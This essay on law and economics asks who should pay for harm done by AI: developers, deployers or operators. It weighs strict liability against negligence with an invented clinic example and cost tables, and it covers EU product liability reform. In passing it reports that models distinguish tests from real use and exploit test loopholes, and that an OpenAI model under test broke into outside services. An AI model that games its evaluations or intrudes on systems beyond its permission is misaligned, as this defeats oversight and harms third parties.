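# Who should be liable for harm done by AI: allocating strict liability, negligence, criminal exposure and reputational sanctions among developers, deployers and operators

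## Liability as an incentive, and the firms and people it can reach

Liability is the legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying the person who suffered it. For accidents, most of the rules come from tort law, the body of private law that lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury. Courts developed these rules in cases about railways, explosives, cars and medicines, and are now starting to apply them to artificial intelligence. An AI system usually involves several firms and people. One company trains the underlying model, another builds it into a product, and someone supervises what it does. When the system injures a patient or damages a stranger's property, legislators and courts have to decide which of them pays and under what conditions.

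Liability compensates victims after an accident and gives potential injurers a reason to be careful beforehand. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, argues that liability must be justified largely by the accidents it prevents, because lawsuits are a very expensive way to compensate victims. Several estimates suggest that the system spends a dollar or more on legal and other costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. Ordinary insurance compensates people far more cheaply, so if liability prevented no accidents, it would be better to replace it with insurance.

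A liability rule is best judged by how much it leads each firm and person to spend on preventing future accidents. This test is narrower than justice, because many people think a wrongdoer should pay simply for having done wrong. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, accepts that this idea matters to them but leaves it out of the models for convenience.

Safety regulation is another tool, and it can require precautions in advance. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, favor using both regulation and tort law, but would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. Courts can judge a new kind of accident on its facts while regulators are still drafting rules, and a firm has more reason to follow a safety rule if victims can use a breach as evidence against it.

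### The chain from developer to victim

The developer is the firm that trains the AI model and supplies it to others. The deployer is the firm that builds the model into a product or service, or uses it in its own business. The operator is the person who runs or supervises the system when it acts. A third-party victim is someone harmed who has no contract with the developer or the deployer, such as a cyclist hit by a driverless delivery van.

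These terms are not standard. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 calls the developer of a system its "provider". *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) splits the deployer's role in two, keeping "deployer" for the firm that adapts the model and calling the business that uses it a "user". Some papers and bills use "operator" for a company.

Developers have the earliest chance to prevent harm, because they can test a model for dangerous or unreliable behaviour before release and add safeguards against misuse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They also found that reliable testing has become harder, because models more often distinguish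 tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A developer's spending on tests may therefore reduce risk by less than the amount spent suggests.

Deployers decide which tasks an AI system gets, which records and tools it can access, and how closely to monitor it once it is running. Under the AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems must use them as instructed and assign human oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, according to *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026). A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system counts as its provider under the Act, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

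Operators, such as nurses or loan officers, see individual outputs and can check a recommendation before it takes effect. Reed and colleagues warn of a clear risk that operators will at some point stop using their own judgment and rubber-stamp the system's suggestions. Victims can often do nothing. A patient who receives the wrong dose, for example, did not choose the software and may not know it exists.

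The chain is awkward for lawmakers because knowledge and control are split among different firms. According to Reed and colleagues, developers know how their models fail but not how customers will use them. Deployers are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they adapt the model for the settings where harm occurs. The business that uses the system understands its own use best, but may not know about weaknesses that its suppliers have found and kept confidential. Some risks appear only when components from different firms run together.

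Reed and colleagues conclude that placing the whole burden on one party makes it answer for matters outside its knowledge and control. This is a strong objection to blaming one party but a weaker one to making it pay, because a firm that expects to pay has a reason to find out what it doesn't know. It can demand test results, bargain over contract terms, or drop a supplier that refuses.

### Four instruments

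Under strict liability, someone who causes harm must pay for it even if they were careful, provided the victim sues and proves the harm and its cause. Courts reserve it mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. Van der Merwe and colleagues think building the most capable AI models could conceivably qualify in the United States. But they point out that judges are reluctant to add activities to this category and rarely apply strict liability to dangerous objects the maker has already sold.

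Product liability law offers another route to strict liability. The EU has had product liability rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The revised directive treats AI systems as products and covers the makers of defective software and components. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. A firm that sells an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) under its own brand will then be liable for injuries to people without proof of fault, but not for money the agent loses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The victim must still show a defect, so this is a qualified form of strict liability. American law is less settled. Van der Merwe and colleagues found few rulings on whether software is a product, and the most common answer appeared to be that it is not, unless a physical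 product contains it.

Members of the European Parliament are divided over whether to bring back separate AI liability rules. One Green member said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

Under negligence, a defendant pays only if it took less than due care, meaning the precautions that a court requires. Here too the victim must sue, but must also show that the defendant failed to take those precautions. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Schäfer and Schönenberger, 1998) gives the classic formula, which the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution if its burden B is less than the probability P of the accident multiplied by the size L of the loss, or B < PL. The paper interprets this as comparing the cost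 of one more precaution with the harm it would prevent.

Judges seldom have such figures, so they rely on observable signs, such as a breach of a safety statute or a failure to follow industry practice. Negligence is the ordinary rule for accidents, and it already covers AI developers. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a company that releases a powerful system without properly evaluating it for misuse or adding effective safeguards, and a criminal who then uses it to make a computer worm. They think the company could plausibly be liable, although some courts might call the misuse unforeseeable and dismiss the claim.

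Criminal exposure is the risk of being prosecuted by the state and fined or imprisoned. It arises from breaching a criminal statute, usually with a guilty state of mind such as intent or recklessness, and some offences require no actual harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues reserve criminal sanctions for egregious breaches of safety rules, as a tier above regulators' ordinary fines. Shavell treats them as one response to injurers who cannot pay damages, since a person without assets can still go to prison. In the US Senate, members of both parties have pushed for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. A government can also sue in a civil court, as California did in November 2026 after an OpenAI system broke into another company (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered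 changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

A reputational sanction is the loss of customers, investors, staff or trust after harm becomes known. Rather than a court imposing it, each customer or employee decides separately whether to leave, in response to publicity that may be unfair. Shavell reasons that if buyers knew exactly how risky each product was, they would pay less for the risky ones, and the makers would have the right incentive even without liability. But buyers rarely know that much, and a third-party victim has no business to withdraw.

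### Why an actor who does not bear the loss takes too little care

Economists study liability with a small model. An actor spends an amount x on care. The chance of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises, and an accident does harm of size L. On average the activity then costs society

x + p(x)L

which is the cost of the precautions plus the expected harm. The best level of care is the x that makes this total smallest.

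Shavell illustrates the model with an accident that causes a loss of 100. With no care, the chance of an accident is 15%, so the expected total cost is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the chance to 10%, for a total of 13. High care costs 6 and lowers the chance to 8%, for a total of 14. Moderate care is best, even though high care would prevent more accidents, because the extra 3 spent on high care reduces expected harm by only 2.

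If the actor must pay for any harm, its total cost is x + p(x)L, the same as society's, and it chooses moderate care out of self-interest. If it will never pay for harm, its cost is just x, so it spends nothing on precautions and the chance of an accident stays at 15%. This can happen even when the actor is well-meaning and understands the risk, because it would pay for the precaution and other people would get the benefit. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes AI developers in this position when the law is uncertain, with each bearing the full cost of its precautions while the reduction in risk spreads across society.

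An actor that expects to pay for only part of the harm has a weaker version of the same problem. If it expects to bear a fraction f, it minimises x + f·p(x)L, so it skips any precaution that costs more than f times the harm prevented. In Shavell's example, moderate care costs 3 and prevents 5, so an actor that expects to bear less than 60% of the loss will not take it. Schäfer and Schönenberger list several reasons why injurers pay only a fraction. Some stay anonymous, some have less money than the harm they do, and some injure many people too slightly for anyone to find it worth suing.

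Negligence can lead to the same level of care in a different way. If the court sets due care at the moderate level, a careful actor pays 3, while a careless one has an expected cost of 15. The two rules differ in other ways, including how much of the risky activity people choose to do.

The model assumes that actors know p(x), that they can pay L, and that courts get the facts right. Each assumption fails in some AI cases, and much of liability law consists of rules that correct for such failures.

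It also has only one injurer. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that when any one of several parties could have prevented an accident, the loss should fall on the cheapest cost avoider, the party able to prevent it at the lowest cost. Schäfer and Schönenberger explain that if everyone could bargain in advance for free, they would arrange for that party to take the precaution. Patients cannot negotiate with a software company before an accident, so the court places the loss on the party that would have agreed to take the precaution.

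### The clinic example

The following case and its numbers are invented. A developer supplies an AI model. A clinic chain, the deployer, uses it in an assistant that renews prescriptions. A nurse, the operator, supervises the renewals. The assistant may renew a drug that has become dangerous for the patient, causing $1,000,000 in harm. Without precautions, the chance of such an accident in any year is 10%.

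Testing the model for prescribing errors costs the developer $20,000 a year and lowers the chance of harm by 4 percentage points. Monitoring by the clinic chain costs $15,000 and lowers it by 3 points. Review by the nurse costs $5,000, mostly in time, and lowers it by 1 point. For simplicity, the reductions add up and patients cannot protect themselves.

| Precautions taken | Cost of care | Yearly chance of harm | Expected harm | Total cost |
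|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Nurse review only | $5,000 | 9% | $90,000 | $95,000 |
| Clinic monitoring only | $15,000 | 7% | $70,000 | $85,000 |
| Developer testing only | $20,000 | 6% | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| Monitoring and review | $20,000 | 6% | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| Testing and review | $25,000 | 5% | $50,000 | $75,000 |
| Testing and monitoring | $35,000 | 3% | $30,000 | $65,000 |
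| All three | $40,000 | 2% | $20,000 | $60,000 |

Each precaution prevents harm worth twice its cost, so all three pass Learned Hand's test. The nurse's precaution, for example, costs $5,000 and prevents $10,000 in expected harm (1% of $1,000,000). Calabresi's test is less helpful because removing one percentage point of risk costs $5,000 whoever does it, and no party can remove all eight points alone, so no single party is the cheapest avoider.

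If none of the three expects to pay, none of them acts, and the waste is $40,000 a year. Making only one of them liable recovers part of that, and the amount depends on which one. If only the developer expects to pay, the total cost falls to $80,000. If only the nurse does, the nurse is careful but the model goes untested, and the total cost is $95,000. That figure also assumes the nurse takes seriously a debt of $1,000,000, which no nurse could pay.

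Sharing the loss among three parties also cannot give all of them a financial reason to take precautions. Each precaution prevents a loss of only twice its cost, so a party gains from taking it only if it expects to bear more than half of the loss, and three parties cannot each bear that much.

These totals leave out legal costs. If every dollar paid to patients adds another dollar in legal expenses, and patients recover for every accident, the best-case total rises from $60,000 to $80,000 a year. Liability is still worth having, but the gain is half as large.

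### The order of the decisions

A lawmaker who wants to move the clinic from the top row of the table to the bottom row must make several choices, and the later choices depend on the earlier ones.

1. Which standard applies, strict liability or negligence? The answer need not be the same for every party.
2. How should the loss divide between developer and deployer? Colorado's 2026 law, for one, divides it by relative fault in certain discrimination cases, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026).
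3. How much of it, if any, should the human operator bear?
4. Can the parties who owe the money actually pay? A start-up with $200,000 in the bank has little reason to fear a judgment for five times that.
5. Should the law require insurance, or merely encourage it, and will insurers reward careful firms with lower premiums?
6. If some victims never trace their injury to an AI system, should those who do trace it collect more than their loss, and when should prosecutors step in?
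7. How much prevention will the fear of a damaged reputation supply without any help from the courts?
8. Once all of this is in place, who is left with the blame, and could that person or firm have prevented the harm?

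## Choosing between strict liability and negligence

The choice between strict liability and negligence decides who pays when a firm takes every precaution a court would require and still causes an accident. In the clinic example, the three precautions cost $40,000 a year and leave $20,000 a year in expected harm. The firms pay that $20,000 under strict liability, but the patients bear it under negligence because everyone took due care.

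To keep the arithmetic simple, we can treat the developer and the clinic chain for now as one firm responsible for all three precautions and for any harm. That firm buys all three precautions under either rule, so strict liability and negligence lead to the same level of care.

### How much of the activity goes on

Shavell (1980), in an article that shares its title, *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, with Schäfer and Schönenberger's, showed that the rules differ in how much of the risky activity they allow. An injurer chooses a level of care x and an activity level y, such as the number of miles to drive. Each mile brings expected harm l(x), so total harm is y·l(x). If a(x, y) is what driving is worth to the driver after the cost of care, the gain to society is

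a(x, y) − y·l(x)

Under strict liability the driver pays y·l(x), so the driver's own gain is the same as society's, and the driver chooses the care and mileage that are best for everyone. Under negligence a driver who takes due care pays nothing for accidents. The y·l(x) term drops out of the driver's gain, and the driver keeps adding miles until another mile would bring no benefit. In Shavell's example, the driver goes out on a whim even though the trip puts pedestrians at risk.

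Businesses behave the same way, but the effect works through prices. Under negligence, careful taxi firms owe nothing to injured pedestrians, so their fares leave out the cost of the injuries and people take too many taxis. Strictly liable firms add the cost to the fare, and demand falls.

Now suppose the clinic's assistant saves staff time each year. The table compares three values for this saving, and the firm takes all three precautions in each case.

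| Yearly value of the assistant | Gain to society | Firm's gain under negligence | Firm's gain under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | −$30,000 | −$10,000, so not used | −$30,000, so not used |
| $50,000 | −$10,000 | $10,000, so used | −$10,000, so not used |
| $70,000 | $10,000 | $30,000, so used | $10,000, so used |

The rules lead to different decisions only when the assistant is worth between $40,000 and $60,000. That range is $20,000 wide because a careful firm still causes $20,000 of harm. If the precautions had cut the risk to 0.1%, the range would be $1,000 wide and the choice of rule would hardly affect who used the assistant. So the activity-level argument for strict liability is strong for systems that stay dangerous despite everyone's precautions, and weak for systems that careful people can make safe.

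A court could in principle find that using the assistant at all was careless. Shavell doubts that courts can do this, since judges would have to decide how many miles a person should drive or how much an industry should produce. In the clinic case they would need to know that the assistant is worth $50,000, which only the clinic knows.

Negligence also gives firms too little incentive to take other safety measures that courts leave out of due care. Shavell's example is research into safety technology. A firm that already meets the legal standard gains nothing in court by inventing a better precaution. This gap is serious for AI because existing methods for testing and controlling models are unreliable.

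Strict liability, in turn, fails to limit victims' activity. Pedestrians who know drivers will pay for any injury have no reason to walk less, even if the law still requires them to cross carefully. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on losses and care can lead both injurers and victims to choose the right level of activity, because each would have to bear the whole loss. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whose activity is more important to control. Shavell uses this to explain why the law imposes strict liability for wild animals and ultrahazardous activities, because the injurers are doing something unusual and risky while the victims are going about their lives.

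A patient renewing a prescription is in the position of those victims, but a business that runs an AI agent all day chooses how often to run it and would have little reason to limit its use if the developer covered every loss. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses from its AI agent. The theory gives that policy some support, but only if customers judge the risk correctly. Shavell's model predicts that customers who underestimate the risk will use the service too much under negligence, while strict liability builds the true cost into the price whatever they believe.

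### What a court has to know

Under strict liability, a court has to determine whether the system caused the injury and how large the loss was. Under negligence, it must also determine which precautions were worth their cost and which of them the defendant took.

If a court does not realise that monitoring works and treats testing and nurse review as due care, the firm will spend $25,000 on those two and leave a 5% chance of harm, for which it pays nothing. Care and expected harm will total $75,000 instead of $60,000. Clinics will also use the assistant whenever it is worth more than $25,000 to them, a third of what it costs society.

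Firms will often obey a court that requires too much care. Suppose the court also requires a second reviewer, who costs $15,000 and lowers the risk from 2% to 1%, preventing only $10,000 of expected harm. Obeying costs the firm $55,000 in all, while refusing costs it $40,000 plus $20,000 in expected damages. The firm therefore obeys, and the total cost to society, including the remaining expected harm, rises from $60,000 to $65,000.

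Negligence is less sensitive than strict liability to mistakes about damages. If courts award injured patients only $450,000, a strictly liable firm takes no precautions, because removing one percentage point of risk costs $5,000 and saves it $4,500. Under negligence the same firm still takes due care, because that costs $40,000, while doing nothing would expose it to $45,000 in expected damages. Strict liability is therefore safer when courts are bad at judging precautions, and negligence is safer when they are bad at valuing injuries.

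Victims cannot tell whether some precautions were taken. The developer keeps its test records on its own servers. If patients cannot prove that the developer skipped the testing, it saves $20,000 a year by skipping it, which raises the risk of harm to 6%.

AI makes these problems worse. *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* (Li, Faure and Havu, 2022) points out that opaque decision-making makes the probability of harm harder to assess, and that accidents may become more common even when every party has behaved properly. The opacity makes it harder for a court to set the standard of due care, and the additional accidents would increase the harm that negligence leaves with victims.

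Victims also have to link the carelessness to the injury. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that a patient who proves the developer did too little testing must still prove that more testing would have prevented this particular error, which is difficult when nobody can trace how the model reached its answer. Ramakrishnan (2026) defends negligence in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that courts have dealt with similar problems before. They judge careless drivers without understanding the neuroscience behind their driving, and carmakers by their policies, release decisions and fatality rates.

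Courts also relax the rules of proof when those rules would prevent a whole class of deserving victims from winning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Guido Calabresi, by then a federal judge, held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and an accident of that kind happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan would go further for AI and let a victim's case go to the jury without more evidence of carelessness if a model does something closely analogous to a crime or plainly fails to perform as people may legitimately expect. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it was careful.

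This is a good answer for obvious malfunctions, such as a chatbot that encourages a suicide. It helps the clinic's patient less, because renewing a drug that has become dangerous may look like an ordinary medical error, which careful people also make.

Both rules give developers mixed incentives to look for dangers in their models. Ramakrishnan warns that test results can be used as evidence that a company's model caused the harm and that the company knew of the danger. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) is more hopeful, arguing that thorough documentation lowers a responsible developer's exposure. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger probably depends on what the tests find. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness, but the company still gains from hiding evidence that its model caused the harm. If an attacker uses a model with downloadable weights, for instance,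 victims may never learn which model it was, whereas a developer that runs the model on its own servers can log its use. Under negligence, at least, a developer may be liable for choosing the riskier form of release without good reason.

### The case for calling frontier AI abnormally dangerous

American courts impose strict liability for a few activities they consider abnormally dangerous, or ultrahazardous, such as blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes that they add frontier AI development to the list.

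The argument starts from how narrow a negligence trial usually is. If an SUV driver runs someone over, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether anyone needed such a large vehicle. Weil similarly expects a developer that performs all the standard tests to escape liability when a user gets around the safeguards and runs a huge scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards would probably fail.

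Weil thinks the best available practice may not be good enough, because making AI systems safe is an unsolved technical problem. Sometimes the right decision is to delay releasing the model. Strict liability gives a company a reason to consider delaying, since following best practice doesn't protect it from liability. Weil also proposes punitive damages for near misses, because some disasters would be too large for any firm to pay for.

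Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues for strict liability based on that summer's OpenAI intrusions, in which a model under test broke into outside services. Porcaro says advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove, which is the usual reason for treating an activity as ultrahazardous. Strict liability would also spare juries from deciphering cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care was. Porcaro would let victims recover from both the company hosting a model and the company using it.

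Courts would have to stretch the existing doctrine. Porcaro concedes that it has traditionally covered physical harm to people or property, which most hacks don't cause. The activity must also be uncommon. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes Restatements, summaries of the law that courts often follow. The most recent one on the subject excludes any activity "in common usage". Ramakrishnan expects dangerous AI capabilities to spread to many developers, which will make the doctrine harder to apply each year.

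*The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) rejects this requirement altogether, arguing that danger is a sensible reason for strict liability but rarity is not, because the requirement exempts every common activity however dangerous it is. By the logic of the table above, this is clearly right, because the remaining $20,000 of harm per clinic does not shrink when a thousand clinics use the assistant. But courts are not bound to follow economists, and a legislature could drop the requirement more easily than a judge could.

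Courts' reluctance to extend strict liability to sellers is another obstacle. In gun cases that Ramakrishnan cites, judges reasoned that the danger came from misuse, not from the sale. This matters a lot for a developer whose customer turns a model into a weapon, but much less for one that runs the model itself, as in the OpenAI case, where the company was closer to a person using dynamite than to the shop that sold it.

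### The replies

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability makes developers pay all the costs of a technology when they collect only part of its benefits. Suppose the clinic's assistant is worth $50,000 to the firm and another $15,000 to people who pay nothing for it, such as relatives who no longer have to chase late prescriptions. Its total value is $65,000 and its total cost is $60,000, so society is better off if the firm uses it. A strictly liable firm compares the $60,000 cost with its own $50,000 benefit and gives the assistant up, while under negligence it keeps it. General-purpose technologies produce many benefits that developers do not capture.

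Shavell proposes keeping strict liability and subsidising the benefits. With a $15,000 subsidy, the clinic would make the right choice. Ramakrishnan replies that nobody could calculate such subsidies for a technology with so many uses, and that they would fail to improve the decisions that matter most. For example, a developer has to decide how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If it must pay whenever someone misuses an answer, it will make the model refuse too often, and a general subsidy will not change that.

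The objection is strongest for information and advice, where the same answer can be both useful and harmful. It is much weaker for an agent that breaks into a hospital's network, because nobody outside the developer benefits from the break-in. A strict rule limited to such behaviour would not make models less likely to discuss medicine. Ramakrishnan is open to a similar rule, a form of strict product liability for egregious malfunctions, because they are strong evidence of carelessness anyway.

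Ramakrishnan thinks Weil is wrong, as a matter of law, to argue in a July 2026 manuscript that negligence does not apply when a harmful behaviour emerges that current science cannot predict or prevent. Weil's reason is that there is no precaution the developer failed to take, but a court might find the release itself careless. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care by marketing a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a stray cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Chatbot developers seem to agree, since Ramakrishnan found none that had defended itself by calling its model's behaviour impossible to predict or prevent. They plead instead that they took reasonable precautions.

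These cases show that juries can punish a reckless release, but not that they can make the finer judgment in the clinic example, where the assistant is worth $50,000 and costs society $60,000. No court would call that clinic negligent. Negligence can therefore deal with the worst decisions to release a model, but victims still bear the cost of ordinary residual harm.

Another reply is that victims may end up paying for strict liability themselves. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, notes that many injured people already have their own insurance, such as health insurance. If firms become liable for every injury, they buy liability insurance that covers much of the same loss and pass the cost on to customers through higher prices, so people pay twice for overlapping cover. Geistfeld concludes that strict liability can leave them worse off even if it makes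 AI safer, when the extra safety is worth less than the extra insurance costs.

In the clinic example, strict liability and negligence can cost the same. If each dollar paid to patients again adds a dollar of legal expenses, strict liability costs $80,000 a year in total. Negligence also costs $80,000 if patients can never prove that the developer skipped testing. The developer then skips it and no claims succeed, so monitoring and review cost $20,000 and the remaining harm is $60,000. Strict liability gets the model tested, but the legal expenses cancel the whole gain.

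Geistfeld's argument depends on victims having insurance, so it is weak for patients without health cover and for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. It will probably still be influential, because Geistfeld is the reporter, or lead drafter, of the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI. If judges rely on that project as they have relied on the Restatements, its position on strict liability could matter more than any single court decision.

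Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, defends negligence for a different reason, because a negligence claim examines what the people who design, test and maintain AI did. Strict liability and product liability focus on the technology, which lets those people distance themselves from the harm. Choi also doubts the usual claim that strict liability forces developers to use what they know, because the rule works only as a penalty if they do not know how to prevent the harm at a reasonable price. Such a penalty cannot improve precautions, but it can still persuade a firm to release less, and Choi accepts that critics who think AI is not ready for the public should prefer strict liability.

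The protection Choi's approach offers depends on the standard of care. Under the ordinary standard of reasonable care, a court can find a whole industry careless. Choi thinks customary care, the standard for doctors and lawyers, may suit AI better while its practices are still changing. A developer would then be liable only if it followed the practice of no recognised school of practitioners, or if its work was plainly unacceptable. This would give engineers room to disagree, but it would also let the industry set its own standard. If no developer tested for prescribing errors, the clinic's patient would have no claim, and the developer would have no legal reason to start testing.

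Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, argues that relying on tort law is premature while AI norms are still forming. Weil (2025) disputes this in *The Case for AI Liability*. Frazier's argument is a stronger objection to negligence than to strict liability, because a court can apply strict liability without deciding what a careful developer would have done.

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that no single rule should cover all harm done by AI, and that the right rule depends on the use and the type of harm. Economic reasoning supports this view. Strict liability makes most sense where the danger remains after every precaution, the victims are strangers and few outsiders benefit from the risky behaviour, as when a company tests a model that can hack. Negligence, with a lighter burden of proof for claimants, is better suited to a chatbot that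 answers medical questions for millions of people.

### What Europe has chosen

The EU has considered most of these options. According to Li and colleagues, the European Parliament called in 2020 for strict liability for the "operators" of high-risk AI systems, meaning firms and others in control of a system, and fault-based liability for everyone else. The Commission instead proposed two directives in 2022, one to update product liability and one to make fault easier to prove in AI cases. Only the product liability directive became law.

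The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's foreseeable uses and its ability to keep learning after release. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) explains to small Austrian firms that a developer can also be liable for harm from a faulty update or a missing security update, as long as it still controls the software. Januschewsky, who builds software, thinks the directive matters more to such firms than the AI Act does.

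To find a defect, a court has to judge how safe the product should have been. If people are entitled to expect that an assistant never renews a dangerous drug, each bad renewal shows a defect, and the developer pays for the remaining $20,000 of harm to the clinic's patient. If they are entitled only to a system that errs as rarely as the best systems do, the patient has no claim against the developer of a well-tested assistant. The directive then works much like negligence and does nothing to limit the activity.

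The directive is more generous about proof. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. They must also do so if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, which is close to what Ramakrishnan wants American judges to do. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim can also benefit from a presumption by showing that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

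It also lets a manufacturer escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, unless a country has chosen to remove that defence. Weil worries most about harmful behaviour that current science cannot predict, and in a country that keeps the defence, a frontier AI developer may owe nothing for the resulting harm.

The law may still differ between EU countries on 9 December, despite the deadline. A victim can normally sue a private company only under the national law that implements a directive. Austria consulted on its bill until 12 November and, according to Januschewsky, had still not sent a government bill to parliament five days before the deadline. Until Austria implements the directive, victims there must rely on the old statute, which judges have to read in line with the directive as far as its wording allows. Anyone advising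 a firm or a victim has to check each country's law.

The other proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have kept negligence but changed the burden of proof. If a company refused a court order to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system, the court could have presumed that the company had breached its duty of care. The proposal also contained a presumption of causation. A patient suing the clinic chain would have had to show that the chain failed to monitor the assistant as the law required, that this failure was reasonably likely to have influenced the assistant's output, and that the output caused the injury. The court would then have presumed that the failure led to the output, unless the chain proved otherwise. For systems that were not high-risk, this presumption would have applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove.

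This would have helped claimants link careless testing to a particular error, which is the gap Weil describes. It would also have covered deployers who make no product, and kinds of loss the product directive leaves out. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

The withdrawal became controversial again after the OpenAI intrusions. In a European Parliament debate on 22 October 2026, as Stanciuc reported, the Socialist vice-president Alex Agius Saliba called it "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook, although parts of it are not yet in force. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Henna Virkkunen,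 the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, has repeatedly said the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. But Axel Voss, from Kokalari's centre-right group, is among the members who see gaps in the law.

The AI Act imposes duties on developers before anyone is hurt, as Kokalari and Virkkunen point out, but it does not entitle victims to compensation, so it cannot replace a liability rule. The product directive does not fill that gap in cases like OpenAI's. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company hacked by an AI agent cannot. A developer also has a defence if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, which probably protects the developer of a model still being tested in an American laboratory. For now, victims in such cases have to prove fault under national law, without the presumptions that the Commission withdrew.

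## Dividing liability between developer and deployer

The calculations so far have treated the developer and the clinic chain as one firm. They are separate companies, and each buys a precaution only if it saves that company more than it costs. Lawmakers therefore have to decide how much of the loss each should face, and simply giving every party a share works badly.

### Why a share of the loss is too little

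Suppose the law makes the developer, the clinic chain and the nurse strictly liable and splits each $1,000,000 loss equally among them. Testing costs the developer $20,000 a year and prevents $40,000 of expected harm, but the developer saves only a third of that, about $13,300, so it skips the tests. The clinic chain would have to spend $15,000 on monitoring to save $10,000, and the nurse $5,000 on review to save $3,300. Since none of them takes precautions, the yearly cost to society is $100,000, the same as if nobody were liable.

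Each of the three parties would need to bear at least half of the loss. Those shares add up to at least 150%, but only 100% of the loss can be allocated.

Holmstrom (1982) found the general form of this problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, which studies groups whose members share the result of their joint work and are tempted to free-ride on one another. Rasmusen (1987) restates the paper's opening theorem, that a contract dividing all of a team's output among its members cannot lead them all to choose the efficient level of effort.

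The reasoning is short. Let y be the harm that the parties' precautions prevent, and let x be what one party spends on care. Society wants that party to keep spending until another dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of harm, or

∂y/∂x = 1

A party that bears a share s of the loss stops earlier, when

s · ∂y/∂x = 1

Each party chooses the right level of care only if its share of the loss, s, is 1. With three parties, the shares would have to add up to 3, but shares of a single loss add up to 1.

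Holmstrom's solution is for an outsider to run a scheme in which the payments do not add up to the output. In the clinic case, the law could make each of the three parties pay the full $1,000,000, with one payment going to the patient and the other two to the state. All three would then be careful. But together they would spend $40,000 a year on care and expect to pay another $60,000 in liability (2% of $3,000,000), a total of $100,000 for an assistant that costs society $60,000. Clinics would give up assistants that were worth using. The three parties would also gain a lot by compensating the patient without telling the state.

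Negligence produces the same care without the extra payments. Suppose the court requires testing from the developer, monitoring from the clinic chain and review from the nurse. If only the developer falls short, the chance of harm is 6% and it alone is liable. Its expected liability is 6% of $1,000,000, or $60,000 a year, to save $20,000. A clinic chain that alone skips monitoring faces $50,000 to save $15,000, and a nurse who alone skips review faces $30,000 to save $5,000 (ignoring that no nurse could pay a $1,000,000 judgment). So each has a reason to be careful if the others are. Holmström's theorem does not rule this out, because the three no longer share the whole loss, which falls on the patients when all three are careful.

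The result holds under a stricter view of causation. Even if the court excuses the developer for accidents that testing would have missed, the developer still expects to pay 4% of $1,000,000, or $40,000, which is twice the cost of the tests. The result also holds if two firms might be careless together. If the developer and the clinic chain both cut corners while the nurse is careful, the chance of harm is 9%. However the court splits the expected $90,000, one firm must bear at least $45,000 and would do better to take care, leaving the other to pay all the damages.

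| Rule | Who takes precautions | Yearly cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, a third each | Nobody | $100,000 |
| Strict liability, 60% developer, 30% clinic chain, 10% nurse | Developer | $80,000 |
| Strict liability, half each for developer and clinic chain | Both firms, if they act when they only break even | $65,000 |
| Negligence, with due care set for each party | All three | $60,000 |
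| Strict liability for the developer, negligence for the other two | All three | $60,000 |

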